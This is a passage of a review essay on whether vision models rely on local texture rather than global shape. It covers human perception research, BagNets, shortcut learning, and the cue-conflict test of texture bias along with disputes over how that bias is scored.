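# Local features versus global form as a source of fragility in vision models

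## Local features, global form and the claim about fragility

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a category name, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Since about 2012, almost all the good ones have been neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train a network without specifying which aspects of a picture it should use. They run labelled pictures through it and, after each batch, adjust the weights slightly so that the correct labels score higher.

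Psychologists have long held that people recognize objects in pictures mainly by their overall form. Many networks seem to rely instead on small details, such as a patch of fur or the curve of an ear. Some researchers think this difference explains why networks misclassify pictures that someone has altered very slightly to fool them, and why they can make many more errors on pictures unlike those they trained on.

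### How a network classifies an image

The usual training set in this literature is ImageNet, a collection of web photographs sorted by the object shown. The common version has 1,000 categories, with about 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 for testing. More than a hundred of the categories are dog breeds, so training on ImageNet involves a lot of distinguishing between dogs' coats. The trained network scores each picture for all 1,000 categories, and the category with the highest score is its answer.

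A convolutional network processes an image in layers. In the first layer, a small grid of weights, perhaps 3 by 3 pixels, slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the products. The sum is high where the image matches the pattern in the grid, such as an edge at a certain angle. Each later layer does the same to the sums from the layer before it, so later layers can respond to combinations of edges, and then to combinations of those.

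A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. If every layer uses a 3-by-3 grid and moves it one pixel at a time, each layer widens the receptive field by two pixels, so a unit in layer L has a receptive field 2L + 1 pixels wide. Real networks also move some grids two pixels at a time, and each such layer doubles the amount that every later layer adds. In ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer test network, the last units have a nominal receptive field 483 pixels wide, which is wider than the network's usual 224-pixel-square input.

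The receptive fields of those units therefore cover the whole cat. But a receptive field is only an upper limit on which pixels can affect a unit, and pixels near its centre tend to affect the unit far more than pixels near its edge. ResNet-50 also averages its last units over all positions before it scores the categories, which discards much of the remaining information about where each feature was.

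A vision transformer has no sliding grid. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who introduced the design in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2021), cut the image into squares called patches. A 224-pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 pixels a side. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for its position, and then updates all the patches several times over by an operation called attention. For each patch i, the network computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v, and replaces the patch's content with a weighted sum over all patches j:

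new content of i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the query vectors. A patch whose key fits the query well gets a large weight, wherever it lies in the image. An ear and a tail can therefore affect each other from the first layer. This makes it easier for a transformer to use the arrangement of distant parts, though whether it does depends on training.

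In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026), vision transformers and CoCa, a model trained on images and captions, were at least as accurate as the human participants and more accurate than the convolutional networks. The dispute is about how the models reach their answers and how changes to the image affect those answers.

One sort of change is deliberate. An adversarial example is an input altered by an optimised, usually small, change so that a model misclassifies it. For an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes the network's loss L, a measure of how wrong its answer is, as large as possible while no pixel moves by more than a set amount ε:

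maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The limit on how much each pixel may change, ε, is typically 4 or 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute, for every pixel at once, whether lightening or darkening it would increase the network's error more, and then change all the pixels accordingly. The altered image looks like the original to a person.

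Distribution shift is a difference, which can arise without an attacker, between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. Examples include images from a new camera, scenes with snowfall, and sketches in place of photographs. One well-studied family is common corruptions, which are non-adversarial damage such as noise, blur, weather and compression. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built the standard test in 2019 by applying 15 such corruptions, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's test images. These corruptions don't depend on the network being tested, whereas an adversarial change is the worst one that a search against that network can find. An explanation of errors on foggy images may well not help explain adversarial examples.

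### Four kinds of information in a picture of a cat

In a photograph of a cat whose fur has been replaced with elephant skin, the wrinkled grey skin is texture, a surface pattern that repeats across a region and is still recognisable in a small piece of it. Local shape is the contours and corners that fit within a small part of the object, such as the point of an ear or the curve of a claw. Global shape is the object's overall form, such as its silhouette. Configuration is the spatial arrangement of the object's parts, such as the eyes below the ears and the tail at the far end from the head.

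Different alterations to the cat remove different things.

| Change to the picture | Texture | Local shape | Global shape | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant skin replaces the fur | changed | mostly kept | kept | kept |
| Small squares of the picture, shuffled | kept | kept within each square | lost | lost |
| Solid black silhouette | lost | kept along the outline | kept | lost inside the outline |
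| Eyes and mouth trade places | kept | kept | kept | changed |

Writers on this subject often group texture and local shape as "local features", and global shape and configuration as "global form". These groupings can obscure which cue a network used. A network that answers "cat" to an image of a cat with elephant skin may have used the silhouette, but it may equally have used the two pointed ears, which are local. A network that still answers "cat" when a cat image is cut into squares and shuffled doesn't need the silhouette or the arrangement, but we can't tell from its answer whether it used the fur or the ear tips. The size of the squares also matters, since a large enough square holds a whole face with its arrangement intact.

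### How people recognise things

Discussions of how people perceive local and global form usually start with David Navon's *Forest Before Trees* (1977). Navon made large letters out of small ones, such as a big H composed of little S's, and asked people to name either the large letter or the small ones. They named the large letter faster. When the two differed, the large letter slowed people down in naming the small ones, but the small ones hardly interfered with naming the large one. Psychologists call this global precedence. It is evidence about which level people take in more readily when the small letters do little except mark positions, whereas in a photograph of a cat, the parts also help identify the whole.

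Much of the stronger evidence comes from faces. Robert Yin's *Looking at Upside-Down Faces* (1969) tested people's memory for pictures of faces, houses and aeroplanes. Faces were the easiest to remember upright and the hardest upside down. Turning a picture upside down leaves every feature in it, so a viewer who relied only on individual features should have lost about as much accuracy with houses as with faces.

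Andrew Young, Deborah Hellawell and Dennis Hay found the composite-face effect in 1987. They joined the top half of one famous face to the bottom half of another and asked people to name the top half. People were slower when the halves lined up to look like a new face than when the halves were offset sideways. This difference disappeared when the faces were upside down.

James Tanaka and Martha Farah reported the part-whole effect in 1993. People in their study learned a set of named faces and then had to pick out a feature, such as Larry's nose, from two options. They did better when they saw each nose in Larry's face than when they saw the noses alone, even though the rest of the face was identical in both options. The advantage did not appear for upside-down faces, scrambled faces or parts of houses.

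Both effects are signs of holistic perception, in which people take in parts together, so that changing one part alters how they see the others. Researchers often call this "configural" processing too, which has caused confusion because they also use the term for other abilities. In *The Many Faces of Configural Processing* (2002), Daphne Maurer, Richard Le Grand and Catherine Mondloch separated three abilities that had been given the name. Sensitivity to first-order relations means noticing that there are eyes above a nose above a mouth, which is enough to tell that something is a face. Holistic processing binds the features into one whole. Sensitivity to second-order relations means noticing small differences in spacing, such as how far apart the eyes are, which helps to tell one face from another. A viewer could in principle have one of these abilities without the others. For example,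 a program that only measured the distance between the eyes would be sensitive to second-order relations but would not process the face holistically.

It is less clear how much the behavioural tests prove about mechanism, and insects give a good reason for caution. Avarguès-Weber, d'Amaro and colleagues (2018), in *Does Holistic Processing Require a Large Brain?*, rewarded 12 honeybees with sugar for choosing one of two photographs of human faces. The bees chose correctly 86% of the time with whole faces and 60% with only the inner features. Putting the inner features back inside the outer part of the rewarded face restored performance to about 86%, which is the part-whole pattern. When the bees had to choose between the rewarded face's inner features set in the other face's outer part and the whole of that other face, they scored 45%, no better than chance, which is the composite pattern.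 Avarguès-Weber and colleagues took the results as consistent with holistic processing. But a system that stored the rewarded photograph as a single template and chose the closest match would behave in much the same way, since the bees did well only in the two conditions that offered the full rewarded photograph.

Faces may be special. Tanaka and Farah found no part-whole advantage for houses, and people show holistic effects for other objects mostly when they are experts in them, as birdwatchers are with birds. For everyday objects, the human evidence is mostly about shape. In *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning* (1988), Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two- and three-year-olds an unfamiliar object, called it a "dax", and asked which other things were daxes. Some candidates had the same shape but a different size or material, while others matched in size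 or material but had a different shape. Children mostly extended the word by shape, and this preference was stronger in three-year-olds than in two-year-olds and strongest in adults. It was weaker when the experimenters asked only which things went together, without using the new word. So the experiment partly measured beliefs about what names refer to, which are quite different from the visual process of recognizing an object.

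A more direct comparison comes from *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in 2026. Participants saw objects with the shape of one category and the surface texture of another, and the experimenters told them which to name. Without shading to convey depth, participants named the shape category correctly on 87% of trials and the texture category on 56%. They could therefore often recognize a category from its texture, even on an object with a different category's shape.

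Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, used visual anagrams, which are pictures that people see as one thing in one orientation and as another when turned. The two views share every pixel, so a difference in what people see cannot come from the overall amount of any colour or contrast. But turning a picture also rotates each small contour, so these anagrams separate configuration from local shape less cleanly than rearranging square pieces of a picture without rotating them.

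The best-known theory of everyday object recognition treats parts and their arrangement as equally important. In *Recognition-by-Components* (1987), Irving Biederman proposed that people break an object into simple volumes, such as bricks, cones and cylinders, and recognise it from these volumes and the relations between them. He called the volumes geons and proposed about 36 of them. A mug and a bucket are both a cylinder with a curved handle, but the handle joins the side of the mug and spans the top of the bucket. In this theory, the parts alone can't distinguish the two objects, and neither can an arrangement without identified parts. Anyone who accepts the theory therefore has to reject the usual choice between "local" and "global".

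### Where the picture of holistic humans breaks down

Global precedence depends on the size of the figure and on the viewer's age and culture. Ronald Kinchla and Jeremy Wolfe found in 1979 that people named the small letters faster than the large one once the large letter exceeded roughly 6 to 9 degrees of the visual field, about the width of a fist at arm's length. Children often favour the local level until adolescence, and older adults lose some of the global advantage. Elinor McKone and colleagues reported in 2010 that East Asian participants had a clear global preference on Navon's figures, while participants of European descent slightly favoured the small letters.

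Jules Davidoff, Elisabeth Fonteneau and Joël Fagot tested the Himba, a people of northern Namibia, in 2008 and found local precedence, although the same participants could process the figures at either level. People can therefore prefer the small elements and still see the large form well, and an experiment that asks them to choose between the two levels measures only their preference. Avarguès-Weber and colleagues list baboons, capuchin monkeys and chicks among the species that favour the local level, and humans, honeybees and one species of fish as consistently favouring the global level.

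People can also categorise objects to some extent from texture alone. In *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization*, observers looked at synthetic images that kept the statistics of a photograph's features at a chosen layer of a neural network. Even with the simplest of these images, they could tell some categories apart at better than chance. They did best with broad categories, natural rather than manufactured objects, and colour images.

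Brain recordings complicate the simple contrast between human and network vision. In *Texture-like Representation of Objects in Human Visual Cortex* (2022), Akshay Jagadeesh and Justin Gardner made synthetic images that contained the same complex features as a natural photograph, but in scrambled positions. People easily picked out the real object from the scrambled ones. Jagadeesh and Gardner could not make the same choice using brain-scanner recordings of category-selective cortex, the regions that respond more strongly to some categories, such as faces, than to others. The responses to an object and to its scrambled counterparts were too alike, and ImageNet-trained convolutional networks failed in the same way. The brain recordings did predict how well people sorted images into categories, so noise in the recordings does not explain the failure.

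The cortex still contained information about arrangement, however. When Jagadeesh and Gardner weighted the responses to suit the particular image, natural arrangements stood out more. Jagadeesh (2022), in *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, concluded that visual cortex extracts a basic set of complex features, which attention and the task at hand select and combine. On this view, the cortex and the network start with rather similar features, and the human advantage comes from how the rest of the brain uses them.

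Networks are good at predicting brain responses to pictures, and many neuroscientists have taken that as a sign that brains and networks recognise objects in similar ways. That inference may need rethinking. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people who viewed photographs, texture versions with no recognisable object, and cut-out objects without their backgrounds. They then tried to predict the activity from the internal features of five kinds of network, one of them a vision transformer. The predictions were most accurate when people looked at the texture versions. Even for responses to the original photographs, features computed from the texture versions predicted nearly as well as features computed from the photographs themselves.

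Two features of the design limit what the experiment can show. Participants viewed each picture passively for a tenth of a second, so the task did not require them to recognise anything. The cut-out objects also kept their surface texture, such as a cat's fur. The experiment therefore compares texture with whole objects, and leaves open whether global shape alone would have predicted much.

*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) states the same conclusion in its title. It starts from the finding that making networks better at recognising objects does not reliably make them better at predicting brain responses. Shared coding of texture would explain this, because a network could get better at using an object's overall form without its texture features becoming more like the brain's.

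Studies of single neurons have produced mixed evidence. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports a bias towards texture in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage in object vision. The experimenters recorded from neurons there while independently varying the shape, texture and pose of novel objects. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) used neurons' responses to steer two image generators, one tending to produce texture-like pictures and the other object-like ones. From earlier to later visual areas, the neurons' preference shifted gradually towards the object-like generator. The study acknowledges that the generators differ in more than their pictures, so the cause of the shift is uncertain. Still, the shift counts against the idea that the visual brain codes only texture.

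### The claim in four premises

The argument that links all this to the failures of networks has four premises, which writers often run together.

1. People recognise objects mainly by global form.
2. Networks recognise them mainly by local features.
3. This difference causes the networks' adversarial examples and their errors under distribution shift.
4. Removing the difference would remove those failures.

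The argument that relying on local features makes vision models fragile is appealing because it has an obvious mechanism. Fine texture consists of faint variations between neighbouring pixels, so a faint change can overwrite it. An attacker would have to repaint a large part of the picture to turn a cat's silhouette into an elephant's. Blur and noise also destroy the texture of fur long before they destroy an outline.

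The evidence above mostly supports the premise that people rely mainly on global form, at least as a description of behaviour. Adults do better with shape than with texture, extend names by shape, and easily spot a natural object among scrambled ones. But they also use texture when it is available, and their preference for global form varies with the person and the size of the image. The premise is wrong if it means that human visual cortex represents whole objects without any texture-like features.

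The premise about networks is known mainly from a 2019 experiment in which Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed networks images like the cat in elephant skin and found that they tended to name the texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes that this result shows a bias towards texture. A different kind of test gives the premise some support. According to a Swiss newspaper report, Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks on 240 images from 48 everyday categories. The images included black silhouettes, patches of texture without an outline, and pictures filled with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner detail but not its large outline. The networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette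 was available, and none reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions. These results show that networks are worse than people at recognising objects from silhouettes alone, but not that they ignore the silhouette in an ordinary photograph of a cat, where fur, ears and outline all indicate the same animal.

The causal premise requires more support than either of these, because networks could rely on local features and also be fragile without one causing the other. For instance, something in their training might cause both. The mechanism also has a gap, at least for adversarial examples. A score that adds up evidence from the entire image can change a lot when every pixel shifts by a tiny amount, so an adversarial change too faint to see might still fool a network that uses only global shape.

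Even if reliance on local features causes some of the failures, correcting it may not make a model robust, because fragility may have other causes. Researchers also disagree about whether engineers can remove this reliance from existing networks. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that texture bias in purely feed-forward convolutional networks is rooted in their architecture, that more data or more varied training images will not fix it, and that the field needs designs built to integrate information across the whole image. If Kayyam is right, retraining such a network on better images can't test whether correcting the bias reduces fragility, because this difference from human vision would remain.

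## Recognising objects from small patches alone

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks called BagNets to test how well a network could do with local features alone. Each unit of a BagNet receives input from only a small patch of the picture, and the network never compares patches with each other. It therefore cannot use an object's silhouette or the arrangement of its parts unless these fit inside a single patch.

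### How a BagNet reaches its answer

Brendel and Bethge replaced most of the 3-by-3 convolutions in ResNet-50 with 1-by-1 convolutions. A 1-by-1 convolution combines the features at only one position, so it doesn't widen the receptive field. The three resulting networks, called BagNets, have final receptive fields 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide. A BagNet processes the whole image in one pass, but Brendel writes in the published code, *bag of local features models*, that the result is equivalent to splitting the image into individual patches.

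For each patch p, the network computes a list of 2,048 numbers, φ(p). It then multiplies these by a set of weights for each category c, which gives the patch's evidence for that category:

e_c(p) = w_c · φ(p)

The image's score for the category is the average over all N patches:

S_c = (1/N) Σₚ e_c(p)

The model chooses the category with the highest average score across patches. Since each patch contributes separately, anyone can check exactly which parts of a picture produced that choice.

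The patches that give BagNets the most evidence for a tench, a large fish, often show human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. BagNets recognise flamingos by their beaks, and bridegrooms by the place where the suit meets the neck. Their success proves that small regions are enough for recognition, but not that texture is enough, because some of these regions contain local shapes such as beaks.

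Small patches alone are enough to recognise objects surprisingly often. With 17-pixel patches, the network's top five categories included the correct label for 80.5% of ImageNet's test images, about the same as AlexNet, the 2012 network that drew the field towards deep learning. With 33-pixel patches, the figure was 87.6%. The table gives the accuracy of retrained versions from berenslab's *BagNets v2*, an update of the original code.

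| Patch width | Share of a 224-pixel-square image | Top answer correct | Correct label in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 0.2% | 46.1% | 70.4% |
| 17 pixels | 0.6% | 58.3% | 80.8% |
| 33 pixels | 2.2% | 65.5% | 86.3% |

Published figures for the original networks differ by several points. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) give top-answer accuracies of 41.4%, 55.1% and 61.3% in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. Numerical precision may be the reason, because berenslab found that the original 33-pixel network scored from 58.0% to 66.7% depending on the precision used.

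### Why shuffling the patches changes nothing, and when it does

An average does not depend on the order of the numbers in it. Suppose someone cuts a picture of a cat into four patches that don't overlap, and the network assigns them this evidence:

| Patch | Evidence for "cat" | Evidence for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Top left: ear tip | 4 | 1 |
| Top right: eye | 3 | 2 |
| Bottom left: fur | 1 | 2 |
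| Bottom right: tail | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 1.5 |

The answer is "cat". If the ear tip and the tail trade places, the "cat" column becomes 0, 3, 1, 4, and its average is still 2. The average is the same for all 24 arrangements of the four patches. To be sensitive to arrangement, a network would need a term that depends on two patches at once, such as an extra point for "cat" when the ear is above the fur, and a BagNet has no such term. Brendel and Bethge point out that, for a BagNet, five loose wheels would be better evidence for "bicycle" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

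The patches in a real BagNet overlap, so shuffling an image can change the network's answer even though it does not represent how patches are arranged. If a 224-pixel image is cut into 16 squares, each 56 pixels wide, and the squares are shuffled, a 33-pixel patch that lies wholly inside one square is unchanged. A patch that crosses a seam now contains pieces of two squares that were not neighbours before, so its evidence can change. Only a quarter of the possible positions for a 33-pixel patch lie wholly inside a square, compared with 59% for 17-pixel patches and 79% for 9-pixel patches. In principle, a BagNet could also use features that appear at the seams. That seems not to help much, since Doshi and colleagues found that BagNets were close to chance at naming both objects when the same pieces formed two different ones.

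### How closely ordinary networks resembled BagNets

Brendel and Bethge compared BagNets with the standard networks of the time. VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, was the most similar. Its category scores correlated with a BagNet's at 0.70 for 9-pixel patches, 0.79 for 17-pixel patches and 0.88 for 33-pixel patches. Two networks can produce similar scores for different reasons, so Brendel and Bethge also tested how the networks combined evidence.

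One test used an algorithm that scrambles a photograph while preserving the statistics of its local features. People found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. However, the algorithm preserves statistics taken from a network's hidden layers, which favours a network of that type. The algorithm doesn't work for ResNets or DenseNets, another family of deep convolutional networks.

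Another test masked parts of the image. In a BagNet, masking several well-separated regions at once lowers a category's score by exactly the sum of what masking each one alone would take away:

S(x) − S(x with all masks) = Σᵢ [S(x) − S(x with mask i)]

Distant parts of an image interact in a network's calculation if changing them together has a different effect from the sum of changing each one alone. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

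The deeper networks also depended less on small regions. Brendel and Bethge masked 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13% of the image, chosen using the 17-pixel BagNet's evidence. The average probability of the network's original answer fell to 0.15 for VGG-16 and to 0.37 for ResNet-152, which has 152 layers. For every network tested, masking the regions that mattered to a BagNet lowered this probability more than masking regions chosen by methods with full access to the network itself. The networks therefore used many of the same regions as BagNets, though the deeper ones did more than add up the evidence from them.

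Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, trained an ordinary 18-layer ResNet on 20 ImageNet categories. They took images that the network had classified correctly, cut each into 16 squares and shuffled the squares. The network still classified 67% of the images correctly, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. Local content was therefore enough for about two thirds of the images. The network may have needed the original arrangement to recognise the rest, or the edges between the shuffled squares may have misled it.

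### Why training finds local features

Training rewards a network for correct labels, and BagNets show that small regions are enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. Speaking to The Register (2019), Robert Geirhos asked "why bother checking whether the shape matches, too?" if textures solve the dataset.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, treat this as one case of a wider problem. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test images like the training images but fails on other kinds. In their example, a simple network was trained to tell stars from moons. The training images always showed stars at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved the task using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned position, and its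 accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the objects.

Fur, unlike position in this example, is part of what most cats look like. But a network that relies on fur classifies images as if fur defined a cat, so it goes wrong when having fur and being a cat don't coincide, as with a hairless cat.

Sufficiency can't be the whole explanation, because the outline would also suffice for many photographs. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They built artificial datasets with two features and varied both properties. In one dataset, the core feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time, while a second feature did so only 85% of the time but was 64 times as strong in the input. Networks relied on the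 stronger feature more than the statistically best classifier would have. Deeper networks did so more, and purely linear ones hardly at all.

They also derived a result for a simplified two-layer network with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Let aᵢ be the strength of feature i in the input, and let μᵢ measure its predictivity. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

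a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04. The less reliable feature therefore wins once it is about 1.24 times as strong. Because the derivation uses several approximations and the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, it is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

In images, a feature's availability depends partly on its area. When the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the label, an 18-layer ResNet favoured the circle if it had four times the square's area, even when the circle's colour was less reliable. Hermann and colleagues suggest that networks favour textures and backgrounds for the same reason, since both cover many pixels. They argue by analogy for textures, but have direct evidence for backgrounds. Networks trained to classify birds did better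 on birds in misleading surroundings when the experimenters shrank the background or removed its colour.

Availability and predictivity may also be harder to separate in practice than in their definitions. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose as its correlation with the correct label rose.

### What cropping and the training task contribute

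Engineers usually train vision models on random crops. For each image, the program picks a rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the area and stretches it to the standard size. This often cuts off much of the object's outline but leaves plenty of texture, such as fur, which makes the outline a less reliable guide to the label.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the effect with cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that name the shape, out of those that name either the shape or the texture. When they took crops from the centre of each image instead of at random, shape bias rose in all four networks they tried, including from 28% to 38% in AlexNet and from 11% to 16% in VGG-16.

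They also altered the training images by distorting colours, blurring and adding noise. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, and the changes in the last three rows are cumulative.

| Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Centre crops | 28.4% | 70.7% |
| Random crops with colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| The same, with crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7% | 73.5% |
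| The same, with more frequent alterations and longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The trade-off with accuracy is expected if local features are useful for predicting ImageNet's labels. The table also counts against Kayyam's claim that more varied training images will not fix texture bias in convolutional networks, although a higher shape bias could partly reflect greater use of local shape.

The training task mattered less. Learning to tell many dog breeds apart might push a network towards texture, so Hermann and colleagues trained networks on tasks that don't use category labels, then trained only the final layers to name ImageNet's categories. ResNet-50's shape bias was 22% with ordinary labels, 32% when it was trained to detect how far an image had been rotated, and 37% with SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar descriptions to two altered versions of the same image. But a network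 trained on ordinary labels with SimCLR's image alterations reached 40%, so the alterations probably account for most of SimCLR's advantage.

The result for rotation is also weaker than it looks from the percentages. The network named the shape in 14% of all images, almost the same as with ordinary labels. Its shape bias rose because it named the texture less often, in 30% of images rather than 48%.

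### Whether networks use only local features

BagNets show that a network can classify most ImageNet images from small patches, but not that ordinary networks, which can use larger regions, do so. The 11-point gap between the retrained 33-pixel BagNet and ResNet-50 suggests that information from larger regions helps with some images. Distant parts of an image also interact in the deeper networks' calculations. Doshi and colleagues found that some newer transformers depend heavily on such interactions.

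Ordinary convolutional networks can learn shape when the training labels depend on it. Hermann and colleagues (2019) trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on Navon's large letters made of small ones. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. A BagNet with 17-pixel patches did better on the small letters.

Networks trained on ImageNet also contain information about shape that has little effect on their answers. Hermann and colleagues froze two such networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and trained linear classifiers on the activity of their inner layers to identify the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images. With AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 66% of the time. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66% and 81%, and guessing would have given about 6%. Yet the answers of the networks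 themselves, trained on centre crops, matched the shape in only 19% of the images for AlexNet and 16% for ResNet-50. Information about shape became harder to extract in AlexNet's final layers and after ResNet-50 averaged over positions.

A decoder can find information that a network never uses, and it may pick out the two ear tips rather than the silhouette. Mummadi and colleagues came closer to showing that the network could use its shape features. They kept all the convolutional weights of their 18-layer ResNet fixed and adjusted only the normalisation parameters, which scale and shift each feature, using photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings. The network then classified 130 of 400 cue-conflict images by shape, up from 63. They concluded that ordinary networks learn shape-based features "but assign little weight to them".

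### Predictive features that people ignore

People, like networks, may not use all the useful information in a picture. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) tested how people choose among unfamiliar features. Participants learned to sort artificial figures made of coloured patches into five categories. Both the overall shape and a second feature indicated the category. Depending on the experiment, the second feature was the position and colour of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure.

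When test images kept the second feature but had no coherent shape, participants performed at chance unless that feature was the colour of the whole figure. This was so even when only 80% of the training images contained the shape and all of them contained the second feature. With whole-figure colour, about half of the participants relied on colour and the others on shape, and more relied on colour when it was more reliable than shape.

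Malhotra and colleagues then removed the shape. Participants learned whole-figure colour almost perfectly and patch size moderately well, but they stayed at chance on the single patch and the single segment. A new group did no better on these, despite being told what to look for, seeing each image for three seconds instead of one and being offered a larger bonus. The likely obstacle was having to check several colours or positions at once and remember which category each belonged to. These were arbitrary cues on invented objects, so the result doesn't mean that people ignore fur or beaks.

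A ResNet-50 learned all four features when there was no shape to use. When shape was available but less reliable, it relied on the other feature. Malhotra and colleagues then took a network already trained on repainted photographs to increase its shape bias, froze every layer except the last, and repeated the test. The network still relied on whichever feature predicted the category better. People's preference for shape in these experiments therefore came partly from limits on what they could learn, and a network without those limits lost its shape bias as soon as another feature was more predictive.

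## Texture bias and the dispute over how to measure it

To find out whether a network uses texture or shape, experimenters can show it images in which the two conflict and see which one its answer matches. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018; presented at a conference in 2019) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which produced the image of the cat in elephant skin. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network.) The method, called cue conflict, became the standard test of texture bias. Later researchers have objected to its images, its answer screen and its score, and their own tests gave different results.

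### How the cue-conflict test works

Geirhos and colleagues also tested four networks on black silhouettes and edge drawings, which have little or no texture. The networks did much worse than people on both. But they had not been trained on such images, so either the missing texture or the unfamiliar style could explain their errors. Images that blend two photographs look more like the training images.

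The source images were 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds and 48 images of textures. They covered 16 categories: five animals (cat, dog, elephant, bear and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and aeroplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). For animals, the texture image was typically a patch of skin or fur. Few manufactured objects have a surface that identifies them, so the texture image for "bottle" showed many bottles side by side. The experimenters replaced any source image that one of the four networks misclassified.

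They blended the images by style transfer, a technique that uses the internal features of a trained network. Let F_k(p) be the response of feature k at position p. In the cat photograph, the technique tries to preserve these responses position by position. From the elephant skin, it takes only how strongly each pair of features responds together, added up over the whole image:

G_kl = Σₚ F_k(p) F_l(p)

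The sum discards the positions. A program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until the responses to it resemble those to the cat and the sums resemble those for the elephant skin.

The test set contained 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The analysis excluded the 80 images in which both cues came from the same category. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing. They had a second and a half to click on one of 16 category icons. The experimenters told participants that there was no right or wrong answer and did not mention shape or texture in the instructions. For the networks, they mapped ImageNet's 1,000 categories onto the same 16.

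Shape bias counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

A deeper ResNet trained on Open Images, another photograph collection, had a similar bias, so ImageNet alone does not explain it. The architecture doesn't determine the score either, since ResNet-50 reached 81% after training on photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings.

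### One score for very different networks

Because the formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue, a network that recognises almost nothing can get the same score as one that recognises almost everything. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give this example:

| | Names the shape | Names the texture | Names neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
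| Network A | 8% | 2% | 90% | 8 / (8 + 2) = 80% |
| Network B | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80 / (80 + 20) = 80% |

Network B recognises shapes ten times as often as network A. The shape bias score can also rise without any improvement in recognising shape. A network that went from naming the shape in 20% of images and the texture in 60% to naming each in 15% would double its shape bias, from 25% to 50%, while getting worse at both. A milder version of this happened with Hermann and colleagues' rotation-trained ResNet-50.

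The problem also affects comparisons with people. Suppose that, when asked about one cue at a time, people name the shape correctly in 90% of images and the texture in 60%, while a network does so in 30% and 20%. Shape accuracy divided by the sum of the two accuracies is 60% for both people and the network, although people recognise the shape three times as often. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, people were much better than any of the networks at classifying objects with substituted textures by their shape, and a ratio alone could hide such a gap.

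### Objections to the images and the answers

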